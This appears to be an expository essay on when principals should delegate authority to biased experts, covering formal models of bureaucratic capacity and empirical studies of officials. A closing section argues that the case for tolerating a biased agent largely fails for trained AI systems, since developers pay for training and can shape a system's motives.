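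Extreme disagreements have the opposite effect when the expert can't choose what to study. In a later paper, *Communication in the shadow of catastrophe*, Szalay and Deimen (2021) find that a greater chance of extreme states makes communication worse and pushes the principal towards delegation. The threat of bad communication is useful only when the expert can avoid it by choosing what to study.

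She must also be able to see what he studies. Otherwise he would study his own ideal anyway, and she would lose 0.47 by asking for advice. An analyst who can show her which files he requested would want to do so, because that would persuade her to listen.

Finally, she must commit to keeping the decision. Suppose r = 0.8 and she chooses between advice and delegation only after seeing what he has studied. He studies his own ideal and expects her to delegate, because by then her loss is 0.40 if she delegates and 0.47 if she asks for advice. Her plan to rely on advice is therefore not credible, and she loses twice as much as she would if she could commit to it.

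With r = 0.4, the principal's threat to ask for advice instead of delegating still has some effect on the agent. He learns just enough about her interests to make her willing to delegate, and she loses 0.80. She would lose 0.60 if she could commit to taking advice and 1.20 if she had delegated from the start.

### Which arrangement suits which setting

The rankings differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what the agent has yet to learn and what the principal can see.

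| Model | Can the agent prove what he found? | Does she see his research effort? | What he chooses | What she must commit to | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dessein | No | He already knows | Nothing to learn | Not overruling him | Authority, unless bias is large |
| Argenziano and colleagues | No | Either way | How much to learn | Nothing | Advice, if bias is small |
| Che and Kartik | Yes | No | How hard to look | Nothing | Advice, from someone with a different opinion |
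| Deimen and Szalay | No | Yes | What to learn about | Keeping the decision | Advice, if extreme disagreements are likely enough |

Authority suits an expert whose knowledge is already complete, or who can get an exact answer at a fixed cost, provided the principal can refrain from overruling the expert. An experienced surgeon is a better candidate for authority than a newly formed research unit. Asking for advice is more attractive when the expert still has most of the learning to do and would dislike the decision an uninformed principal would make.

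Verifiable evidence helps advice by limiting lying and rewarding an adviser who finds something to show. If the principal can neither check his evidence nor see his effort, the case for advice is much narrower. In the model of Argenziano and colleagues, it then holds only for smaller biases than when she can count the trials.

If there are only two possible decisions, it may not matter whether the principal asks for advice or delegates. *Accept or Reject* finds that, when the principal is uninformed, informative cheap talk about whether to accept a project leads to the same outcome as delegation. She can only follow the agent's recommendation or ignore it, not adjust it towards her own view. Ilinov and colleagues similarly find that advice and delegation are equivalent once the principal has chosen the best agent. In the break-up example, the president would follow either recommendation from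 the minister at 60%, so that minister has as much reason to investigate when she keeps the final say as when she delegates.

The principal may also have information to offer. Hidir and Migrow study a case in which both the principal and the agent can investigate, and find that the principal may want to give authority to an agent of low ability. He works harder than he would if she kept the decision, and when he learns nothing he follows her advice.

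## Agencies that lack the capacity to carry out policy

In the pollutant model, emissions match whatever limit the agency chooses. Suppose instead that the agency's toxicologists know the right limit, but it has only a dozen inspectors for 2,000 factories. Some plants ignore the limit, while others cut emissions more than they need to because they fear a careless inspector will wrongly cite them. Emissions may end up higher or lower than the agency intended, and more tests on the pollutant won't change that.

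An agency can have knowledge but lack capacity, a distinction Polga-Hecimovich (2013) draws in *Bureaucratic Circumvention*. Senior officials may be experts in their field but fail to get the policy they want because their subordinates are untrained, their organization is badly designed or they lack money.

### Why a weak agency has less reason to obey

Low capacity obviously makes policy less accurate. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, argue that it also makes officials harder to control. A companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, sets out a model of this kind:

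1. The legislature passes a law that states the lowest and highest permitted outcomes, or it keeps the status quo. The president can veto the law.
2. The agency aims at some policy and misses by a random amount of up to Ω in either direction. Small misses are more likely than large ones.
3. Courts, legislators or the president may step in and replace the result with the legislature's or the president's favourite policy.
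4. If the agency's result lies outside the law, it risks a fixed penalty. Politicians see the result but not what the agency was aiming at, so they may punish an honest accident and can't punish a lucky act of disobedience.

Nobody has an advantage in knowledge here. The legislators understand the policy as well as the officials do.

A simplified example, without the president or step 3, shows how errors weaken the law. The legislature wants an outcome of 0 and the agency wants 0.3. The agency's penalty for breaking the law averages 0.04, in the same units as its squared policy loss.

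If the agency never misses, the legislature can cap the outcome at 0.1. Obeying lowers the agency's policy payoff by 0.2² = 0.04, which equals the penalty for breaking the law, so the agency is just willing to obey. Now suppose the agency can miss its target by up to 0.2. If it ignores the cap and aims at 0.3, it always breaks the law. If it aims at 0.2, it still breaks the law seven times out of eight. Aiming lower reduces its expected penalty by only 0.005 but lowers its policy payoff by 0.01, so it ignores the cap.

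A looser cap works better. With a cap of 0.2, the agency can cut its chance of breaking the law from 7/8 to 1/2 by moving its aim from 0.3 to 0.2. This saves it 0.015, more than the 0.01 it loses by moving. The table shows the best cap for agencies of different capacity.

| Largest possible error Ω | Best cap | Agency's aim | Legislature's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.020 |
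| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.089 |

When an agency makes large errors in carrying out policy, the law can move the agency's aim by at most π/(2Ω), where π is the expected penalty for a violation and Ω measures the size of the errors. Doubling the errors therefore halves this limit.

Huber and McCarty call the direct harm from errors the "efficiency effect" and the harm from weaker obedience the "compliance effect." In the example, the legislature's loss rises by 0.037 when Ω rises from 0 to 0.2. Errors account for 0.007 of this, and the change in the agency's aim accounts for the other 0.030.

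The compliance effect depends on the penalty being the same for small and large violations. If the penalty instead grew with the square of the distance from a legal target, the size of the agency's errors would not affect how much it gained from aiming closer to the target.

Both effects make legislators less willing to start new programmes. In the example, the legislature would replace any status quo more than 0.1 from its ideal if the agency were fully capable, but would tolerate one almost 0.3 away if the agency made errors of up to 0.4. If the agency already runs a programme, its errors affect the old policy as much as the new one, so they no longer discourage reform, but the compliance effect still does.

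### More discretion for an agency that disagrees

In the original pollutant model, the best cap fell as the agency's bias rose. Here it rises. With errors of up to 0.2 and an expected penalty of 0.04, the law can move the agency's aim by no more than 0.1:

| Agency's bias | Best cap | Legislature's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.047 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.097 |

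According to Jo, the two versions of the ally principle diverge in Huber and McCarty's 2004 article. The legislature gives more discretion to an agency whose preferences are further from its own, but it would still rather have an ally.

The extra discretion isn't a sign of trust. The legislature allows it because the agency would ignore a tighter law. (The pattern in the table starts at a bias of 0.1. A perfect ally needs no cap, and the law can bring an agency with a smaller bias all the way to 0.)

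The ally principle can also fail when a president must approve the law. Suppose the president wants 0.5 and the status quo is 0.8. An agency that wants 0.1 will aim no higher than 0.2, even if the law sets a higher floor. Even at 0.2, the president would lose 0.097, compared with 0.09 under the status quo, so she vetoes the law. An agency that wants 0.2 will aim as high as 0.3. The legislature can then write a law that the president just accepts, which reduces the legislature's loss from 0.64 to about 0.05. It does better with the more distant agency because only that agency can be relied on to carry out a compromise the president will accept.

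Huber and McCarty call it counterintuitive that making a centrist agency more liberal can block liberal reforms. In the example, low capacity causes this. If neither agency made errors, the law could move the closer agency to 0.3, and the president would accept.

### Why weak agencies may stay weak

Huber and McCarty argue that politicians in countries with weak bureaucracies can be trapped, with little reason to reform the bureaucracy or the institutions around it, such as courts. The example above suggests one way this could happen.

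Suppose the status quo is 0.25 from the legislature's ideal policy, which gives the legislature a loss of 0.063. The agency's ideal policy is 0.3, but the policy it carries out can miss that target by up to 0.4.

| Reform | Legislature's loss from a new programme | Gain over the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.089 | None |
| Better staff reduce the largest error to 0.3 | 0.069 | None |
| Better courts double the expected penalty | 0.067 | None |
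| Both | 0.043 | 0.020 |

Either reform alone would improve the programme, but not by enough for the legislature to adopt it. The legislature therefore gains nothing from training inspectors unless it also expects the courts to improve, and vice versa. It could escape this trap by making both reforms together, or by making one large enough to make the programme worth adopting by itself. Reducing the largest error to 0.2 would lower the loss from the programme to 0.047.

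The United States did escape this problem. The 1883 Pendleton Act began to replace patronage with hiring on merit, and its rules covered about 80% of federal staff by 1920. Huber and McCarty compare this reform with the number of changes Congress made to the United States Code, which averaged about 240 per two-year term in the decade before the act, about 340 in the decade after it, and later more than 1,300. They don't treat this as proof that the reform caused the increase, and the growth in legislation could itself have created the demand for competent staff.

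Huber and McCarty conclude that politicians should always prefer capable officials, even ones who disagree with them. Sisak and Swank (2026), in *Trust and Policy Capacity*, find an exception in polarized societies. Politicians who are sceptical of new policies may deliberately appoint less capable officials when they face elections, because this makes the state worse at designing policies and affects later decisions about whether to carry them out.

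Presidents can also go around a weak agency. Juscelino Kubitschek did so in 1950s Brazil with executive groups that reported directly to him, and Venezuelan presidents have given social programmes to the army. In Polga-Hecimovich's model, a president compares two agents by adding each agent's squared bias to the variance of that agent's errors. The newcomer also has a set-up cost, which counts for less when the policy matters more. Nobody in the model punishes violations, so each agent aims for the policy he prefers.

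For example, an existing agency with a bias of 0.3 and errors of up to 0.2 gives the president a loss of 0.097. A new agency of perfect allies, with no bias but errors of up to 0.6, gives her a loss of 0.060. She should create the new agency if doing so costs less than the difference, 0.037. Loyalty can therefore make up for larger errors, as the ally principle suggests.

Polga-Hecimovich tested the model on more than 35,000 Latin American presidential decrees. Presidents bypassed the existing agency more often when it was weaker or ideologically further from them, when the policy was more important, and when bypassing it was easier. A president who can bypass a weak agency has less reason to strengthen it.

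### When the agency builds its own capacity

In the models so far, the agency's capacity is fixed. In *Organizational Capacity*, Ting (2011) lets the agency invest in capacity and finds that the effect of disagreement depends on whether the agency can tie its investment to a particular policy.

Inspectors and laboratories are *general* capacity, because they can enforce any limit. The legislature will use them to enforce the limit it prefers, so an agency that dislikes that limit has less reason to build them. *Targeted* capacity, such as a monitoring network that works for only one standard, can't be used this way. Once the agency has built it, the legislature must choose between a well-enforced version of the agency's policy and a badly enforced version of its own.

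Suppose the legislature gains z from enforcement of quality z and loses x² from a policy at distance x from its ideal. The agency has a similar payoff around its own ideal, which is at distance b from the legislature's, but it values enforcement somewhat less when it dislikes the policy. Specifically, it multiplies z by one minus a quarter of the squared distance between the policy and its own ideal. Building enforcement of quality z lowers the agency's payoff by z²/2.

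| Bias b | Quality of general capacity | Legislature's payoff | Policy with targeted capacity | Quality of targeted capacity | Legislature's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.16 | 1.36 | 0 |

With targeted capacity, the agency gets its favourite policy as long as its bias, b, is at most 1. An agency with a bias of 1.5 has to compromise on policy and build more capacity than it would like, or the legislature would reject its proposal. In Ting's model, targeted capacity rises with disagreement in this way if the agency is professional enough, meaning that it values good implementation even of policies it dislikes.

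Disagreement therefore produces a better-run agency, but the legislature doesn't benefit, because the agency builds just enough capacity to make the legislature indifferent between accepting its policy and having no capacity at all. Anyone who judged agencies by how well they carried out their programmes would still rank this agency highest. Whichever kind of capacity the agency builds, the legislature does best with the agency whose preferences are closest to its own.

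Delegation can help when capacity is general. Ting considers two periods. The legislature may let the agency choose policy in the first period, then take the decision back in the second and keep the capacity. For instance, a more politicized agency with a bias of 0.5 values enforcement of the legislature's policy only half as much as enforcement of its own. Enforcement of quality z now costs z² and lasts for both periods.

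If the legislature always decides, the agency builds a quality of 0.5 and the legislature gets 1.0 in total. If the agency decides in the first period, it builds a quality of 0.75. The legislature then gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in the first period and 0.75 in the second, or 1.25 in total. The agency expects to lose the decision after the first period, but it still invests because one period of its favourite policy is worth the effort.

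Ting finds that under many assumptions the legislature becomes less willing to delegate as its goals diverge from the agency's, as the ally principle predicts. When the agency can target its investment in capacity at a specific policy, the legislature never gains from delegating, because the agency can already protect that investment.

*Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021* (Bednar 2023) reports evidence that autonomy builds capacity. Bednar argues that autonomy attracts people who care about policy and encourages them to invest in expertise. He scores the capacity of 261 agencies using personnel records on expertise, experience and retention. The scores predict how long an agency takes to finish its rules, which suggests they measure its ability to act.

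### An overseer with the opposite bias

In Ting's model, the legislature is both the principal and the judge of the agency's work. Often someone else judges that work, such as a court reviewing an agency's rules. In *Political Agency, Oversight, and Bias*, Ian Turner (2020) studies a principal who is affected by the actions of an overseer and an agent who can improve policy by investing in capacity. Turner finds that when oversight strengthens the agent's reason to invest, the principal benefits from an agent whose bias is opposite to the overseer's.

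Suppose a president wants a pollution rule that is worth 2 to her without a monitoring system and 4 with one. The system costs the agency 5 to build. A sceptical court will strike down the rule unless the agency builds the system.

- A neutral agency values the rule as the president does. The system would save a rule worth 4, which doesn't cover the cost of 5, so the agency doesn't build it and the court strikes down the rule.
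- A pro-regulation agency puts an extra 2 on having any rule at all. The system now saves a rule worth 6 to it, so the agency builds it and the president gets 4.

If the court approved every rule, the system would raise the rule's value to either agency by only 2, and neither would build the system. As in the pollutant model, the agency's bias matters only because the agency can lose the policy it wants. The agency would also have no reason to invest if the court were certain to strike down the rule.

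This example favours the biased agency because the president wants the rule in any case. If some rules did more harm than good, she would also have to consider how many of those the agency would get past the court.

### Outside experts

An agency that can't develop enough expertise can get it from outside experts. Doherty (2013), in *Seeking Experts or Agents of Control*, argues that job security and discretion, the rewards in Gailmard and Patty's model, may not be enough to secure expertise in highly technical fields. A medical researcher who cares deeply about treatments, for example, can influence them from a university hospital, with better pay and more prestige than a regulator offers.

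US agencies therefore appoint advisory committees, whose recommendations usually have no legal force. In 2011, about 70,000 people served on them, at a total cost of $395 million, or roughly $5,600 per member. Doherty describes two ways expert committees can improve an agency's knowledge.

An advisory committee can reduce the cost of research for an agency's staff. One such committee advises Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on how well new treatments work before the agency forms its own view. In the pollutant model, the perfect ally wouldn't run tests that cost him 0.10, but he would if a committee's help reduced his cost to 0.08. The legislature would then no longer need a biased agency. The legislature should prefer the committee if its share of the committee's cost is less than the 0.017 it would lose with the best biased agency.

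A committee can also review the staff's finished work, as some do for the Food and Drug Administration's assessments of new drugs. Public criticism can hurt an official's reputation or block a policy he favours, so he has a reason to prepare well. But an official who cares about neither may do less and leave the work to the committee.

Staff may shirk more when they agree with their advisers. Doherty cites an earlier paper by Ting, in which two agents with similar goals and the same task each rely on the other to do it. Advisers who disagree with the staff may push the staff to find evidence they can show. Doherty thinks shirking is a limited problem in practice, because committees usually complement the staff's work and do their own before or after it.

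These committees give an agency knowledge but don't fix its other shortages. A panel of toxicologists can tell the agency what the limit should be, but it can't inspect the 2,000 factories the agency regulates.

Agency heads might also use committees to monitor staff they distrust. Doherty tests this explanation against the need for expertise, using committees that agency heads created or renewed between 2001 and 2011. Agency heads seeking control would use more committees when they disagreed more with their staff, while those seeking expertise would use more if their agencies did more technical work. Doherty reports strong support for the expertise explanation.

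She measures technical work by the share of an agency's employees who are professional or technical, which ranges from 11% to 78%. This is an awkward measure of the need for expertise, since an agency with many scientists already has more expertise than most. Such an agency may appoint committees because its questions are harder, or because its scientists know whom to ask.

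## Evidence on authority, mission and effort

Doherty could count an agency's scientists but couldn't observe what they had learned, or why. Most tests of these models have a similar problem. Testing the whole argument requires knowing how far an official disagrees with his principal, how much discretion he expects, and how hard he works to learn. Researchers have mostly tested parts of it, such as whether authority makes people search harder and whether officials work better for a mission they share.

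### Authority in the laboratory

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game. Their 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich, played for money as principals or agents. In the main versions they played ten rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner:

1. A principal and an agent see 36 cards, one of them face up. That card pays each of them 10 points. Of the cards lying face down, one is the principal's favourite and pays her 40, another is the agent's favourite and pays him 40, and the remaining 33 pay nothing.
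2. The principal keeps the right to choose a card or gives it to the agent, and she can't take it back.
3. Each player buys a chance x of seeing all the cards, at a cost of 25x² points.
4. The player without the right to choose recommends a card. The other player then chooses.

Each player's favourite also pays the other player something, and Fehr and colleagues varied these amounts. Agents bought a chance of seeing the cards. The last two columns of the table show the average chance they bought, with the model's prediction in brackets.

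| Principal's payoff from agent's favourite | Agent's payoff from principal's favourite | Agent's search without authority | Agent's search with authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | 27% (35%) | 59% (45%) |
| 35 | 20 | 17% (35%) | 65% (55%) |
| 20 | 35 | 23% (25%) | 68% (45%) |
| 20 | 20 | 14% (25%) | 68% (55%) |

Agents searched two to five times as hard when they had authority, while the model predicted at most 2.2 times. Part of the reason for the gap is that agents without authority chose not to search at all 29% to 50% of the time, depending on the version, even though a 5% chance of seeing the cards cost only 0.06 points.

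The agents with authority might have worked hard out of gratitude to a principal who trusted them. To test this, Fehr and colleagues ran a version in which a computer tossed a virtual coin to decide who had authority. They found no significant difference in how hard the agents searched.

The experiment also partly tests whether disagreement motivates agents. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent with authority searches harder if he likes the principal's favourite less. In the first two rows of the table, the agent's favourite is worth 35 to the principal, but hers is worth 35 to him in the first row and only 20 in the second. The model predicts that the less aligned agent will search 10 percentage points harder, and he searched about 6 points harder. The last two rows make the same comparison for agents whose favourite is worth less to the principal. The model again predicts a difference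 of 10 points, but there was almost none.

The principals' earnings were just as mixed. When the agent's favourite was worth 35 to them, principals who delegated earned more on average with the less aligned agents (26.6 points) than with the more aligned ones (24.9), which the ally principle rules out. When it was worth 20, they earned less with the less aligned agents (15.0) than with the more aligned ones (17.6), though these last two averages each come from only about 50 rounds. Different people played each version, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

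Without authority, the less aligned agents searched about 9 points *less* in both comparisons. The model predicts no difference, because such an agent's search matters only when the principal has found nothing, and the alternative is then the card worth 10 to everyone. In the first comparison, the less aligned agents expected the principal to search harder, which would justify about two thirds of the drop. In the second, their expectations would justify only about a sixth. Working for someone who wanted a different card may have discouraged some of these agents.

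Principals also delegated too rarely. In the two versions where delegation pays, the model predicts that they always delegate, but they did so only 36% and 43% of the time. Those who delegated earned 30% and 45% more than those who didn't. Practice helped only a little. In a 50-round version with a larger gain from delegating, principals still kept authority in 43% of the last 25 rounds.

Fehr and colleagues think that people dislike being overruled. Some principals who had delegated found their own favourite option, then saw the agent choose his. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had received the same payoff but found nothing. Principals delegated 67% of the time in another version of the experiment, where those who delegated couldn't search and so couldn't be overruled. In a comparable version where the agent could overrule them, they delegated 41%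 of the time.

The models assume that a principal will grant discretion whenever she gains from it. If real principals keep authority even when they would gain from granting it, experts can expect less discretion than the models predict and have less reason to learn.

The experiment leaves out several things that matter in a government agency. The agents paid to look at some cards, which takes a moment, whereas a toxicologist may train for years. The principal couldn't take authority back, so the agents faced no hold-up problem. Since the players cared about the cards only for the money, the experiment can't show how people behave when they disagree about something that matters to them.

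### Autonomy in a real bureaucracy

In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) worked with the government of Punjab, in Pakistan, and about 600 officers who buy supplies for public offices. They shifted authority to some officers from the auditors who approve their purchases, offered others bonuses for good performance, did both for a third group, and changed nothing for the rest.

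Autonomy alone reduced the prices officers paid by about 9%, with no loss of quality. Bonuses had little effect on average. Officers with more autonomy also spent more time on procurement, which fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that authority raises effort.

But prices fell mainly where auditors had tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Where auditors worked promptly, the extra time made little difference. Autonomy therefore seems to have helped largely by removing an obstructive supervisor, not only by motivating the officers. The experiment also didn't measure expertise or vary how far the officers' goals differed from the government's.

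### Officials who disagree with the president

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, found that American civil servants do worse work under a president they oppose, which suggests that disagreement does not generally motivate people. They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party affiliation of almost two million officials. They then looked at more than 15,000 procurement officers, who help choose the government's suppliers and monitor their contracts.

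Spenkuch and colleagues compared each officer's contracts under presidents of the officer's own party with those under presidents of the other party. This rules out, for example, the explanation that Democrats are better or worse at the job than Republicans. When an officer and the president were from different parties, cost overruns rose by about 1% of the contract's initial value, or about 6% of the average overrun. On a $1 million contract, an average overrun of roughly $170,000 would grow by $10,000.

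The effect was concentrated in large contracts with uncertain costs, where an officer's effort is likely to matter most. Complex contracts were also more likely to run late. The higher overruns appeared both when Obama succeeded Bush and when Trump succeeded Obama, so they don't seem to reflect reactions to one president.

Spenkuch and colleagues also found no evidence that managers gave misaligned officers harder contracts or poorer career prospects. In a large survey of federal employees, officials reported working harder and identifying more with their organisation's mission when their party held the White House. This suggests that lower morale explains why misaligned officers perform worse, though the survey relies on self-reported effort. Party registration is also only a rough guide to whether an officer disagrees with what his department is doing.

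These results count against the simple claim that disagreement makes people work harder, but the claim in the models is narrower. In the pollutant model, bias encouraged an agency to run the tests only when skipping them would have led to a limit it disliked.

Suppose two officials dislike the new president's energy policy. One oversees the construction of an office building for the staff who will carry out the policy. Watching the builders closely would save money for a policy he opposes and give him no say over it, so his disagreement gives him a reason to put in less effort. The other drafts the technical rules. His superiors will accept his draft if he can support it with evidence and will otherwise write their own, so his disagreement gives him a reason to do research.

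A procurement officer's job is closer to the first official's. Besley and Ghatak's model predicts that he will do worse under a president he opposes, because he gets less satisfaction from the success of a mission he doesn't share. Ting's model predicts the same, because an agency in it invests less in enforcing a policy it dislikes. The laboratory result is consistent with both models, since the less aligned agents searched less when they had no authority.

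This reply is consistent with the models, but it shouldn't be used to explain away every case in which misaligned officials did worse, because it commits the models to a prediction about jobs like the second official's. If officials who can win influence through research also learn less when they disagree with their superiors, the argument for choosing a biased agent is in doubt. The procurement data can't settle this, because they cover a job in which research brings little influence.

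These findings also don't show that the government would save money by replacing misaligned officers with allies. Spenkuch and colleagues compared the same people over time, so an officer brought roughly the same experience to his work under either president. A newly hired ally would have to learn the job first. A fair comparison would weigh the 1% increase in costs against the new hire's mistakes while learning and the loss of expertise if other officers concluded their jobs were no longer safe.

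### Strengthening the mission

The American study relied on elections to change how well officers' views matched their leaders'. Khan (2023), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, used an experiment to change workers' attachment to a mission. He studied all 710 community health workers in Haripur, a district of Pakistan. They are supposed to visit every household in their area each month, but they receive a fixed salary, have secure jobs, and face little monitoring.

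Khan randomly assigned the workers to several groups. The mission group attended three monthly sessions, where they watched a video of the head of the district's health service describing the programme's purpose, ensuring that no mother or child goes without basic health services, and discussed what it meant for their own work. They also received refresher training in basic skills. A placebo group received only the refresher training. A third group could earn a bonus of up to 2.9% of their salary for visiting more households, and a fourth had both the bonus and the mission sessions.

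Each month, surveyors asked ten households in every worker's area whether she had visited. The table shows the effects relative to a control group that carried on as usual. The last column combines other duties, such as examining pregnant women, screening for tuberculosis and helping to organise vaccination camps. It gives the effect in standard deviations, which are based on how much workers in the control group differed from one another.

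| Group | Change in share of households visited (35.3% in control group) | Change in other duties |
|---|---|---|
| Mission sessions | +5.7 points | +0.125 |
| Bonus for visits | +9.7 points | +0.046 (not significant) |
| Both | +7.1 points | +0.135 |
| Refresher training only | +1.3 points (not significant) | +0.050 (not significant) |

The mission sessions raised visits by about 16%, while the refresher training alone had no clear effect. Workers in the mission group worked about 17 minutes longer a day and visited homes further from their own. The published version, Khan (2025), reports that children's health also improved in the communities these workers served.

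This is good evidence that people work harder when they care about the mission, and it supports the advice to look for a committed ally before accepting a biased agent. But it doesn't separate policy motivation from bias. After the sessions, workers were more likely to believe that the organisation's mission matched their own views, and a year later they were more willing to do extra work for its sake. The sessions may therefore have increased policy motivation, reduced perceived bias, or both.

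The bonus results bear on the objection to Gailmard and Patty that a legislature could simply pay officials to become experts. Workers who received the bonus made more visits but did no better on the duties it didn't reward. When Khan added the mission sessions to the bonus, workers made fewer visits than with the bonus alone and did more of everything else. A payment for expertise could also improve only what it rewards. If an agency paid its toxicologists for each training course, they would probably take more courses but might not get better at judging which substances are dangerous.

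Like the procurement studies, Khan's experiment measured how well people did a job they already knew. His workers didn't have to acquire new expertise, and nobody offered them more discretion for doing so.

### When experts lose influence

According to the hold-up argument, officials will invest less in expertise if they expect politicians to ignore or override them. Much of the evidence concerns departures from agencies, because researchers can see who leaves far more easily than who has stopped learning.

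Spenkuch and colleagues found almost no evidence that civil servants as a whole come and go with presidents. The share who were Democrats stayed nearly constant from 1997 to 2019, whichever party held the White House. But among political appointees, whom the president can remove at will, the share was 49 percentage points higher under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones.

Senior civil servants do seem to respond. Spenkuch and colleagues report that Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2020) found that more of the most senior civil servants left in the first year of a new administration, especially in departments whose employees' views differed from the president's. These two findings are compatible, because senior officials are a small part of the workforce and have the most influence to lose. But Bolton and colleagues estimated the average views of whole departments, so their results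 don't establish whether the people who left were the ones who disagreed with the president.

Bertelli and Lewis used a survey of federal executives to look more directly at influence. Executives' intentions to leave were related to their skills and to how much influence over policy they thought they had. This is closer to what the models describe, but it is only a correlation. An executive who has already decided to leave may take less part in decisions and so report less influence.

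Cameron and de Figueiredo's model of quitting predicts, more specifically, that moderates leave under a hostile president while extremists stay. None of this evidence can test that prediction, because party registration doesn't show whether a Democrat is moderate or radical.

Departures are also an imperfect measure of investment in expertise. When an expert leaves, the agency loses knowledge he has already acquired, but the hold-up problem concerns knowledge that nobody acquires. An agency's turnover could stay low even if its staff stopped learning.

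Schedule Policy/Career, created in February 2026, may eventually provide a better test because it weakens job protection for some career officials and not others. The models predict that those who lose protection will invest less in skills that are useful only in their agency. It is too early to observe this, because if an official decides in 2026 not to spend two years on a specialism, the missing expertise won't be visible until 2028 or later.

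Even then, a simple comparison between the two groups could mislead, because officials in policy posts might have changed their behaviour under a new administration anyway. Researchers would need records of training and specialisation from before the rule to check whether the two groups had been following similar trends. They would also have to separate the effect of losing job security from that of any loss of influence over policy, since these are different reasons not to learn in Gailmard and Patty's model.

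### The link these studies leave untested

The argument against choosing the closest ally depends on the claim that an agent who disagrees more will learn more *because* he gets discretion only if he learns. None of the studies above tests this claim directly. Fehr and colleagues varied disagreement and authority, but the agents received authority before they searched and kept it whether or not they found anything. The officials in the Punjab experiment also received autonomy without having to learn anything first. Spenkuch and colleagues observed changes in disagreement but not in discretion, and Khan changed workers' attachment to the mission without changing their authority.

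A variation on the card game could test the claim. Suppose only the agent searches, at the same cost as before, for a card that pays him 40 and pays the principal 38 if he is close or 35 if he is distant. If he doesn't find it, the pair must take one of two safe cards. His safe card pays him 20 and hers pays her 20. Each player gets 18 from the other's safe card if the agent is close, but only 5 if he is distant.

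In one version, the agent chooses the safe card if his search fails. In the other, the principal does. An agent who cares only about his own points would then behave as follows:

| Who chooses if the search fails | Agent | Agent's search | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Close | 40% | 26.0 |
| Agent | Distant | 40% | 17.0 |
| Principal | Close | 44% | 27.9 |
| Principal | Distant | 70% | 30.5 |

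If the agent is free to choose as he likes, disagreement with the principal doesn't affect how hard he searches, and the principal does better with an agent whose preferences are close to the principal's own. If the agent has to find the card to get the outcome he wants, an agent with more distant preferences searches much harder, and the principal does better with him.

Real people might not behave this way. The less aligned agents in Zurich searched less than the others when they lacked authority, although they had no reason to in the model. If participants saw a conditional promise of authority as much the same as no authority, disagreement might discourage them here too, and the close agent would remain the better choice. A further version could let the principal take back the agent's right to choose after the agent had found the card. Comparing the two versions would show how much of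 the distant agent's extra effort remains when he has to trust a principal who disagrees with him.

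## Whether the models apply to trained AI systems

In the proposed card game, the distant agent searches harder because he pays for the search himself, decides how much of it to do, and gets the card he wants only if he finds it. An AI system, such as a language model that a company has trained to write software or do research, might be in a similar position. The developer would be the principal and the system the agent. The argument for giving a capable system room to develop its competence, even if its goals differ somewhat from the developer's, would then need five premises:

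- Becoming competent costs the system something.
- The system decides whether to become competent.
- The developer can't produce the competence without the system's cooperation.
- The system cares how decisions turn out, or cares about controlling them.
- The system expects more discretion if it becomes competent, and not otherwise.

All five assumptions are plausible for a toxicologist deciding whether to spend two years on a specialism, but the first three are mostly false for a language model in training.

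### Who pays for training

Developers usually first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a *grader* (often an automated program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developers pay for the computers and electricity, and the model gives up no salary or free time.

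Training can also make a model gather information more often even if the model has no desire to learn. Suppose a model answers questions about pollutants and reads the whole toxicology file first in 30% of its attempts. It answers correctly 80% of the time when it reads the file and 40% when it doesn't. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their scores, the share of attempts that include reading the file rises to 46% after one round, 63% after two and 77% after three.

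Biologists use the *Price equation* to describe this kind of change. Under the equation, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. In the first round here, that is 0.084/0.52, or 16 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning and finds that it tracks the spread of traits closely. Traits that correlate with high reward become more common, even if they don't cause it, and those that correlate with low reward become rarer. But a trait that appears in none of the attempts can't spread, even if the grader would have scored it highly.

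According to *Select and Improve* (2026), much of the effect of reinforcement learning comes from selecting among strategies the model already learned from its initial training text, and using different strategies for different problems. Improving the strategies sometimes contributes less than this selection. Since the developer also chooses the initial text, it has a lot of control over both which strategies the model learns and which it uses.

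This removes the reason for preferring a biased agent. In the pollutant model, a perfect ally wouldn't run tests that cost him 0.10, because they were worth only 0.083 to him. A developer that pays for the learning can spread the cost over every decision the system makes. If training costs 1,000 in the same units and the system sets a million limits, the cost per limit is 0.001. The developer then loses 0.001 per limit with a perfect ally and about 0.018 with a system whose bias is 0.129. For most trained skills, then, the developer should want the closest ally it can get.

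Gailmard and Patty's legislature couldn't pay slackers to learn, but an AI developer rewards learning directly at every step of training, so an expert with no agenda of its own is at least possible. But the developer has to be able to score the work, and the AI has to try the right behaviour often enough for the grader to reward it.

### What training makes the system care about

A legislature chooses among candidates whose motives are already formed, while a developer can try to shape an AI system's motives. OpenAI, for example, has built a set of realistic conversations to train traits such as honesty, concern for human welfare and *corrigibility*, or openness to correction. If this works well enough, the developer can make a committed ally and does not need bias as a substitute for commitment.

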